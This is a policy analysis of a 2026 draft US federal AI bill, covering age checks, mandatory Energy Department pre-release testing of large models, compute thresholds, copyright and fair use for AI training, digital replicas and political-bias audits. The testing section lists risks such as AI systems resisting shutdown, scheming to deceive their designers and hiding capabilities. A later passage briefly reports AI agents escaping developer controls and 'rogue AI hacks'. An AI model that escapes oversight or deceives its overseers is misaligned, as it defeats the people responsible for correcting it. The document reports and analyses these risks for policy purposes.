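The disagreement over Title IV is about how companies would react. The Record reports that a duty of care would require highly effective age verification. This contradicts Section 422 of the draft, under which nothing in KOSA requires a platform to verify ages or collect new data about them. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues more carefully that companies will check ages under the House bill even though it also doesn't explicitly require them to, because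 they could be liable if they should have known that a user was a teenager. The same could happen under Title IV, although a platform could avoid much of the risk by making its design safer for everyone.

Courts have not treated all age checks alike. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages, reasoning that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them. That ruling gives Title V only limited support, because most of what a chatbot writes is material that minors have a right to read. The Court also declined to intervene in a case over a Texas law on age checks in app stores, and it has not decided whether that law is constitutional. The law remains in effect while a lower court considers it, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026).

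It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia*, the Florida suit against Character.AI, was not prepared to hold that it counts as speech. If higher courts agreed, Title V would be much easier to defend, though adults could still object to having to identify themselves before using a chatbot.

### Free speech and the duty of care

Critics of KOSA's duty of care argue that a platform facing large fines will remove anything a regulator might link to a listed harm, including advice on healthy eating or posts about being gay. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says the duty would "create incentives for censorship". In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, fears that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people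 and says the Trump administration's FTC makes that concern more urgent.

*Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, describes the duty as protection from "online predators, addictive algorithms, and harmful product design." The draft's text supports that description for features such as autoplay, which can keep a child awake whatever the video is about. The description fits less well for recommendation systems, which the draft also counts as design features. A feed that promotes extreme dieting may contribute to an eating disorder because of the videos' content, so a company can fix the design only by showing less of that content. The ban on enforcement based on viewpoint would keep the FTC from punishing one side of a debate, but a cautious company could still hide the whole subject.

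State laws have run into a different constitutional problem because they cover some kinds of site and exempt others. Courts have struck down or blocked online child safety laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia partly for this reason, Roll Call reports. Judges treated the choice of which sites to cover as a restriction based on content or on who was speaking, which the government can rarely justify. The Arkansas court objected that an exemption for sites without user-generated content favoured film studios and traditional media over "the TikTok chef, and the citizen journalist".

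Title IV has similar exemptions for news and sports sites and for streaming services that choose their own programmes. Its sponsors could argue that it burdens speech less than the state laws because it does not require age checks and covers games and messaging as well as social networks. But every duty in KOSA depends on the definition of a covered platform. If a court found that definition unconstitutional, it could strike down the safeguards and parental tools along with the duty of care.

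## Federal testing of advanced AI before release

Title VI of the March draft would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar them from releasing a system until they had done so. The system would not have to pass the tests.

### Which systems and developers Title VI covers

Section 601 of Senator Marsha Blackburn's published text defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as amending the act.

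The duties apply to anyone who develops such a system for commercial use, including, as in Title VII, anyone who owns or substantially modifies it. Taking steps to start a training run is enough, so a company could come under the programme before its system exists. Unlike Title VII, Title VI does not define a substantial modification. A start-up that adapts a very large, freely downloadable model might have to take part as well as the company that trained it.

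Deploying a system means giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody, such as by selling it, offering it online or publishing its weights. A company could therefore use a powerful system internally without breaking the ban on deployment, but it would still have to take part in the programme and answer the department's requests.

### What a developer must do to comply

Section 602 requires developers to participate in the programme and, on request, to give the department whatever it needs to run it. This could include a system's code, training data and weights, as well as details of how the developer built it.

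Breaking either duty, or deploying a system without meeting both, would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A month's violation could cost about as much as training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which its developer, Anthropic, said in 2025 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Title VI does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, or who would seek it.

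Title VI sets no standard that a system must meet. After testing, the department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and it could recommend safeguards. If a model had given testers detailed help with an attack on a power grid, its developer could release the model unchanged the day after receiving the report without violating Title VI. Someone suing the developer under Title VII could later use the report to show that the company knew of the danger, but the testing would be classified, so a claimant might never see the report.

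The department would have no express power to refuse a release, but it might be able to delay one. The draft does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the department to finish its tests. Officials could decide that a developer has not participated until testing ends, and a backlog would then keep the model off the market. The summary from Senator Blackburn's office gives this reading some support, because it describes the ban as lasting until the developer has complied with "program requirements". But the bill's text refers only to the two duties in Section 602 and gives the Energy Secretary no general power to write rules for developers. A court would probably reject an open-ended delay, but the developer could lose months of sales while it sued.

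### What the department would test and report

The department would have to set up the programme within 90 days of enactment. Its tests would estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which includes:

- loss of control, such as a system that pursues unintended goals or resists being shut down;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organisation or other enemy could use the system as a weapon;
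- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

Testers would have to try to bypass a system's safeguards with skill comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the programme would also arrange classified assessments by independent experts.

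Some of these categories would be hard to apply. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers a customer-service chatbot that answers in Spanish after its operator told it to use only English. The department would need its own way to separate trivial failures from dangerous ones. Harm to the labour market would be hard to test for because a test can measure how well a model performs particular tasks, but not how many employers will replace staff with it.

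Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, and then update it every year. The plan must propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. Developers' duties would begin 180 days after enactment, so the first plan would draw on at most six months of compulsory testing.

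The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", including "potential nationalization". The term includes systems that only match human performance across most tasks, if they can also work autonomously for long periods and might modify themselves in ways that escape human control. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these options. Even so, planning for licences and nationalisation fits poorly with Trump's request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

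The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Section 602 has no end date, but developers probably could not be punished for staying out of the programme after it ended.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Blackburn took Title VI almost word for word from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred that bill to the Commerce Committee the same day, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no further action as of June 2026.

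The threshold, duties, penalty and seven-year limit are the same in both texts. Blackburn replaced the earlier bill's definition of AI with the one that applies to her whole package, which should make little practical difference. She also delayed the start. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill set no effective date, so developers would have had to join the programme as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before the programme existed.

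Blackburn's most significant cut was the statement of purposes, in which Hawley and Blumenthal had written that the programme was meant to give Congress the data and insights needed for federal oversight. A developer facing a long delay could have cited that statement as evidence that Congress wanted a study rather than a system of permits. Under Blackburn's version, the developer would have to infer this from the programme's list of activities.

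### The 10^26 threshold

A computing threshold lets a company tell whether its model will exceed the limit before it knows what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses more of these models each year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. According to a forum discussion of the post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), some of these models had advanced the frontier, and the figure includes the later stages of training. Because they fell below Title VI's threshold, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without federal testing. One model above the threshold would have brought the company into the programme,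 but the ban on deployment applies only to systems that are themselves above it.

Title VI would still apply to some of the largest models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model to exceed 10^26 operations, and projects that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. However, outsiders can only estimate how much computing power developers use to train their models. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that Anthropic had trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about three times the threshold, then lowered the estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. The Energy Department might have the same difficulty, because a developer below the threshold would not have to tell it anything, including how much computing power it had used.

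The draft also leaves unclear which operations count toward the threshold. California's SB 53 expressly includes those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model further by rewarding good results. Title VI has no such rule and does not address distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A company could keep a very large model for internal use and sell a distilled version that was nearly as capable but fell below the threshold.

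Lowering the threshold would cover more of these systems, but also more small companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised this objection in November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Congress could reduce the problem by also exempting companies below a set revenue, which Title VI does not do.

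Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to help set limits on their own development. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not capture the skills a model learns from reinforcement learning, such as writing code.

Hawley and Blumenthal anticipated part of the problem by requiring the plan for Congress to include strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". But the department could not change the threshold until Congress approved the new definition.

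### Voluntary testing in Title IX

Developers could still volunteer models below the threshold for federal testing. Title IX would create the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would issue voluntary guidelines, and Section 912 would create a testing programme run jointly by the Commerce and Energy departments. The programme would also be open to sellers of robots and AI agents built on such models.

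The voluntary programme would cover some of the same dangers as Title VI, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. It would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen. These models usually need far less computing power than a large chatbot, so Title VI would probably not cover them.

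Title IX protects companies' secrets more explicitly than Title VI. Section 912 limits access to confidential material that companies volunteer and exempts it from public records requests. Title VI could compel a company to hand over its model weights, but it has no confidentiality clause and no rules for storing the weights securely. General laws on trade secrets and classified information would give some protection. Blackburn also does not explain how the two programmes would share work, although the Energy Department would help run both.

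Title X would support research rather than testing, by giving students, researchers, non-profits and small businesses access to computing power and data donated by federal agencies and companies.

### Government control of releases since June 2026

The Trump administration began reviewing advanced models without waiting for Congress. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, reports that the order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have imposed such a requirement without statutory authority.

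The administration soon used other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban can stop a release because a company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its website. The models returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to limit its GPT-5.6 models at first to customers the government had vetted. The company said it did not think this process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE.

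| | Title VI | June 2026 order | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models covered | Those above 10^26 operations | "Covered frontier models" | Two models |
| Time limit on review | None | 30 days before release | None in advance |
| Power to stop a release | None stated | None | Yes, in effect |

Critics across the political spectrum argue that participation is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), after the administration had reportedly completed the framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it. The complaint in Axios' *Trump's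 shadow AI policy* is that the government intervenes case by case "without clear rules". Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by the business news site PYMNTS.

Title VI would address some of these complaints by setting a published threshold and applying to every company above it. But it would not replace the administration's other powers, because nothing in the title limits the Commerce Department's use of export controls. The Energy Department could not itself stop a model's release, but if its tests showed that the model could help foreign hackers, Commerce could use the findings to justify restricting it.

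### Arguments for and against mandatory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal argue that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, a 2025 press release from Hawley's office). A compulsory programme would include companies that would rather not be examined. The government can also run tests that a private company cannot, because the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and hold classified knowledge about them.

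Others want the government to learn more about what happens inside AI companies. After several AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more information about systems in internal use. Title VI would let the department request information about an internal system, but it would not require developers to report incidents on their own initiative. At the state level, California's SB 53 requires incident reports but did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

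Opponents fear that officials could make demands of companies in return for allowing a model's release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that vetting before release would give the executive branch "an immense amount of leverage" over AI companies, including over what their models may say. This objection is stronger against a licensing system than against Title VI, which does not make release depend on approval. But officials who could declare a company's participation incomplete would still have some of that leverage. A developer that publishes its model's weights could also challenge the ban as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication, which courts rarely allow. It would first have to persuade a court that publishing weights is protected speech.

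RANE warns that the administration's recent restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Title VI might have a similar effect if testing were slow. It would also apply to foreign developers, but the department would struggle to collect fines from a Chinese company that had no American assets and had already put its model weights online.

Another worry is that testing would lead to licensing. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025) of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, called the information duties and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" and said it was certain to grow into active regulation. The duty to recommend licensing requirements supports that prediction, though Congress could ignore the recommendation. The blog also noted that the bill provided no new funding, and Title VI provides none either. A programme without enough skilled testers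 would be more likely to cause the delays developers fear and to miss the dangers its sponsors want it to find.

Title VI is also open to the opposite criticism, that it would let a company release a model that federal testers had found dangerous. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation would allow models to be blocked if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Congress could limit delays under Title VI by adopting the 30-day period in Trump's order, but a deadline would not stop a developer from releasing a model after tests had found a serious danger.

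## Copyright, AI training and digital replicas

Titles XII to XV of the March draft are mainly for creators, the second group in Blackburn's "4 Cs". Title XV would remove the main legal defence for companies that train AI on copyrighted work without permission. Title XIII would help copyright owners find out whether a company has used their work, and Title XIV would regulate labels that record where content came from. Title XII would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance.

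### Fair use and Title XV

A copyright owner generally has the exclusive right to copy a work and distribute the copies. Fair use is an exception that lets others copy without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
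2. the nature of the work (copying from a factual work is easier to justify than copying from a novel);
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The first and fourth factors usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan whole books without permission to build a search tool that showed users only short extracts. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) relies on that decision to argue that AI training is fair use.

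Section 1501 of Senator Marsha Blackburn's published text would end this weighing for AI training by providing that unauthorised copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works to train, fine-tune or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". A copyright owner would still have to show that the developer had copied the work, but training on a text normally involves copying it.

The section has no exception for research, teaching or non-profit use, and it covers all AI, not just chatbots and image generators. A linguist who trained a small program on recent novels to study how dialogue has changed would need permission from each novel's copyright owner.

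Title XV would also make it infringement to use AI to generate content that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works. Nobody could claim copyright in an AI-made adaptation that the original's owner had not authorised. Neither rule mentions fair use. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a commercial parody of a song can be fair use, but a comedian who used AI to write one might lose that defence. The infringement rule also does not exempt licensed works, which is probably a drafting mistake.

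### What the developer of a distilled model would have to prove

Title XV has a special rule for distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Section 1501 presumes that any AI created even partly through "inference, distillation, or similar processes" contains copyrighted material used in training. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, so the rule could cover any model trained partly on text another model wrote. A developer could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, which must show that a fact is highly probable. Most civil cases require showing only that a fact is more likely than not.

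Suppose a start-up wants a small model that answers questions about tax returns. With permission from the developer of a large model, it has that model write 500,000 sample answers and trains its own model on them. The start-up could rebut the presumption in either of two ways.

The start-up could prove that it developed its model "exclusively using authorized materials". If only the sample answers count as materials, a contract with the large model's developer might be enough. But the phrase could also include everything the large model learned from. The start-up would then have to prove, without access to the developer's records, that the developer had permission for every protected book and web page in its training data.

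Alternatively, the start-up could prove that its model neither contains nor can reproduce any copyrighted expression from the large model's training data. It could ask its model a million questions and compare the answers with published tax guides. If it found no matches, that would show that the model had not copied those guides in the test, but would not prove that it never could. The start-up also could not check for copying from books it did not know the large model was trained on.

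If both attempts failed, the law would treat the small model as containing copyrighted material, and selling it might count as distributing unauthorised copies. A publisher suing the start-up would presumably still have to show that its own tax guide was in the training data.

The rule would stop a company from avoiding liability by distilling a model that someone else had trained on pirated books. But it would also put a heavier burden on the company that distilled the model than on the one that copied the books, because in an ordinary copyright case the owner has to prove the copying.

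### How courts had ruled by December 2026

Three trial judges have reached different results in the main cases about training AI on text. Two of them ruled in the same week of June 2025, both in the federal court in San Francisco.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". He also held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download pirated books and keep them in a general-purpose library. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'*. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Because the settlement was for pirated copies, it does not set a price for training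 on books that a company has bought.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors had "made the wrong arguments", as quoted by the law firm McDermott. His order binds only the 13 plaintiffs and leaves open a claim that Meta distributed pirated files. He took seriously a theory of harm called market dilution, under which large numbers of AI-written romance novels could hurt a romance novelist's sales even if none of them copied her books. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Chhabria's view is that training is usually not fair use. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the two judges also disagreed about piracy, because Chhabria did not treat the unlawful source of Meta's books as decisive.

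The third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, was the first on AI training to be decided by a US appeals court. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal research tool on headnotes, the summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The trial judge still rejected its fair use defence in 2025. He found that the tool competed with Westlaw and also considered the potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling, which covered 2,243 headnotes (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

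Mills reads the appeal decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. Such a rule would be a serious problem for chatbot developers, because some already pay publishers for content. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, so Mills's reading is probably too broad.

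The largest pending case is in New York, where *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023. Other newspapers and authors have similar claims before the same judge, Sidney Stein. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the news publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that Stein had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, so OpenAI would owe at least $8.1 billion if the publishers won and the court counted every work separately.

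| Case | Ruling on AI training | Result if Title XV had applied |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Fair use | Not fair use |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Fair use, on the arguments made | Not fair use |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Not fair use | Same |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | None by early November 2026 | Not fair use |

Title XV does not specify whether it would apply to models companies have already trained. The presumption against retroactive liability would favour developers, but Blackburn headed Section 1501 "Clarification". Copyright owners could therefore argue that Congress was only confirming what the law already meant.

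The bill would enact the opposite of the US Department of Justice's position on AI training. The Trump administration wants the courts to settle the question, and in September 2026 the department told Stein that training is fair use. It argued that a model learns statistical patterns from articles, while readers use them for information or entertainment. It also called market dilution "deeply flawed", partly because new works in the same genre do not cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

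The department's filing does not bind the judge. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised the Copyright Office. The office had taken a more cautious view in May 2025, saying that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

### Subpoenas for training records

Developers rarely publish lists of the works they train on, so a novelist may suspect that a company has used her books but be unable to prove it. Blackburn's December outline would have required developers to publish records of their training data. Title XIII of the March draft, the TRAIN Act, would instead let copyright owners ask developers about their own works.

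An owner, or someone acting for the owner, could ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena to a developer of generative AI. The applicant would have to swear that:

- they believe in good faith that the developer trained a model on the owner's work;
- they want the records in order to find out whether it did;
- they will use the records only to protect the owner's rights.

The owner would have to hold this belief sincerely but would not need evidence for it. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and the owner would not need a judge's approval or a lawsuit. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the works it had used, or records that identify them "with certainty". The owner could not share these records without permission, which might make it harder for authors to compare evidence before a class action.

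If a developer refused to comply with a subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Under current law, the developer could still argue fair use. Title XV would remove that defence, so the developer could lose the whole case by not complying.

The cost to developers would depend on how many people applied. Searching a collection of billions of documents could be difficult, and Title XIII sets no limit on requests and does not make applicants pay for the search. A developer could ask a judge to narrow an unreasonable request under the ordinary rules for subpoenas, and a court could penalise anyone who applied in bad faith.

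### Provenance labels and watermarks

Title XIV, the COPIED Act, concerns "content provenance information", a machine-readable record of where a piece of digital content came from and how it has changed. Starting two years after enactment, companies selling tools that mainly create or alter content with AI would have to let users label the results as AI-made. Companies selling tools for creating other work, such as photo editors and word processors, would have to offer provenance labels too. If a user added a label, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove.

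A watermark is information embedded in content and meant to be difficult to remove. Title XIV directs the head of NIST to set up a partnership with industry to develop voluntary standards for watermarks and for detecting AI-made content, but it does not require watermarks.

Because labels would be optional, they would do little to expose deepfakes. Someone forging a politician's speech would leave the label off. Labels would be more useful to a news photographer who wants to show that a picture is genuine.

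The bill would prohibit anyone from knowingly removing or altering a label as part of an unfair or deceptive business practice. Platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users could not remove labels for any reason except security research. The platform rule does not require intent, so a social network could break it if its software automatically deleted labels when compressing photos.

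Title XIV also forbids companies from training AI on labelled work without the owner's consent. Fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement, so it would not defeat a claim under this rule. A newspaper could therefore protect new articles by labelling them, even if Congress dropped Title XV. Developers would find this rule easier to follow than Title XV, because their software could detect and skip labelled work. The rule would not protect the many older works that have no label.

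### The right to control digital replicas

Title XII contains the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone the right to decide whether others may use their voice or appearance in a digital replica. The right would cover only replicas that are highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. People could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime. A licence could last up to 10 years and would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval and could last only five years or until they turn 18, whichever comes first. These limits would not apply to licences under union agreements that cover digital replicas.

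After the person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for 10 years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they had been making authorised public use of the voice or likeness. The draft extends the right to people who died before the bill became law but does not explain how the time limits would apply to them. Under a literal reading, Elvis Presley's estate would get no right, because he died in 1977 and nobody could have filed for renewal when the first 10 years ended in 1987.

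The owner of the right could sue anyone who made an unauthorised replica available to the public. Record companies could also sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract to them. Companies that sell tools would be liable only if a tool was primarily designed or marketed for making unauthorised replicas of specific people, or had little other commercial use. An app advertised as a way to sing like a particular star would expose its seller to liability, which a general-purpose voice generator normally would not.

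| Defendant | What it must have known | Minimum award for publishing a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | That the replica was unauthorised | $5,000 per work |
| Company other than an online service | The same | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | It had received a valid notice or court order | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that did not try | The same | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

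Deliberately avoiding this knowledge would count as having it. Claimants could instead recover their actual losses plus the defendant's profits if the total were higher. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

**Takedown.** An online service could avoid liability for its users' uploads by removing a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible after receiving a valid notice. Services that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the removed file's digital fingerprint. They would not have to search for other replicas.

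The title allows digital replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports broadcasts if the replica is relevant to the subject. It also allows them in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and in documentaries and biographical works that do not mislead viewers into thinking the person took part. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

Platforms would still have a reason to remove lawful parodies. A service that kept one online after a complaint could owe damages if a court disagreed with its judgement, though only actual damages if it reasonably believed the clip was not a digital replica. It would normally owe nothing for removing the clip. If the parody's creator sued the complainant within 14 days, the service could restore the clip without risk, but few amateur comedians could afford a lawsuit. Penalties of at least $25,000 for knowingly false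 notices would discourage some abuse, though the comedian would have to go to court to collect them.

### The dispute between creators and developers

The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023 alongside novelists including John Grisham, and the suit is now part of the New York litigation. The guild alleges that OpenAI copied entire books without paying and built a product that writes text people would otherwise pay authors to write. This is a strong argument under the fourth factor if courts accept market dilution as a harm. If they do not, the guild must show that training has harmed authors in some other way, such as by costing them licence fees.

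Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, reads the Third Circuit's ruling more broadly, arguing in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens companies such as OpenAI. Ross lost even though its users never saw the headnotes, so a chatbot developer cannot assume that it is safe just because its model rarely repeats articles. But Ross was building a direct rival to Westlaw, whereas most chatbot use does not replace a particular book or newspaper.

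Developers reply that authors lose licence fees only if the law entitles them to charge for training. Sag (2026) supports them on this point in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He also argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Justice Department adds that if developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to compete.

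Blackburn's March draft would require permission without making it easier to get, because she dropped the December outline's system for letting authors negotiate licenses as a group.

OpenAI also argues that its models rarely reproduce articles. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure supports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT does not replace newspapers, but it does not address the complaint that the company copied millions of articles to build the chatbot.

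Free-speech groups object to any restriction on training. The digital rights group EFF argues that training is learning from existing works, and that restrictive copyright owners should not be able to endanger it. The comparison with human learning is imperfect because a person can read a library book without copying it. The argument is more persuasive for researchers like the linguist, who must copy novels to analyse them but does not compete with their authors. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of the features that reconcile copyright with the First Amendment, so Title XV could face a constitutional challenge.

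In the New York case, Rijo reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Congress could adopt that distinction by allowing training while making developers liable for answers that copy protected work, but Title XV would prohibit both.

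## Political bias audits, federal purchasing, job reports and data centre costs

The last two of Blackburn's "4 Cs" are conservatives and communities. For conservatives, the March draft includes yearly audits of AI systems for political bias (Title VIII) and limits on which language models federal agencies may buy (Title XVI). For communities, it includes reports on jobs affected by AI (Title II), agreements on who pays for data centres' electricity (Title XI), and the federal testing in Title VI.

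### Yearly audits for political bias

Under Section 801 of the text that Senator Blackburn's office published in March, every provider of a "high-risk" AI system would need an independent auditor to examine it once a year for "any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The December outline had included audits for discrimination based on protected characteristics in general, but under the March text a hiring tool that unfairly rejected women could pass its audit.

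A system is high-risk if its use poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. The draft gives education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The same language model might be high-risk when a school uses it to grade essays, but not when someone asks it for gardening advice. A National Law Review commentary criticized the December outline for giving companies little guidance on which systems would count. The March draft leaves that decision to the FTC and sets no deadline.

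Title VIII does not define "provider", so if a bank screens job applicants with software it bought from another company, the duty to commission the audit could fall on the bank, the software company or both. Title VIII also sets no minimum company size, so the duty could apply to a start-up with three employees.

The provider would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access to its systems. The auditor would have to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence. Financial auditors follow detailed professional standards, but the draft sets none for political bias. It also does not say who may do the audits, so providers could presumably choose and pay their own auditors.

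The provider would have to send the results of each audit to the FTC within 180 days. It would not have to publish them, correct any bias or stop using the system. The FTC could penalise a company for skipping an audit or misleading the auditor, but Title VIII does not prohibit political bias. Federal law generally lets private employers reject people for their politics, although some states and cities forbid it, so an audit could uncover legal discrimination. If a company had advertised its system as neutral, however, the FTC could use a finding of bias as evidence of deception.

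Section 801 would also require ethics training on high-risk AI, and this requirement does use the draft's definition of large "covered entities". These entities would have to train "all personnel" every year, using a curriculum from the FTC. Read literally, the provision would require a supermarket chain that uses AI to manage its stock to train every cashier.

### Whether an auditor could measure political lean

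Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked 10,007 Americans to judge 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions. Across about 180,000 judgments, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as more neutral.

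*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares how six models respond to opposing political requests. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for a Democratic policy and a matching request for the Republican one. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%, while Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95%.

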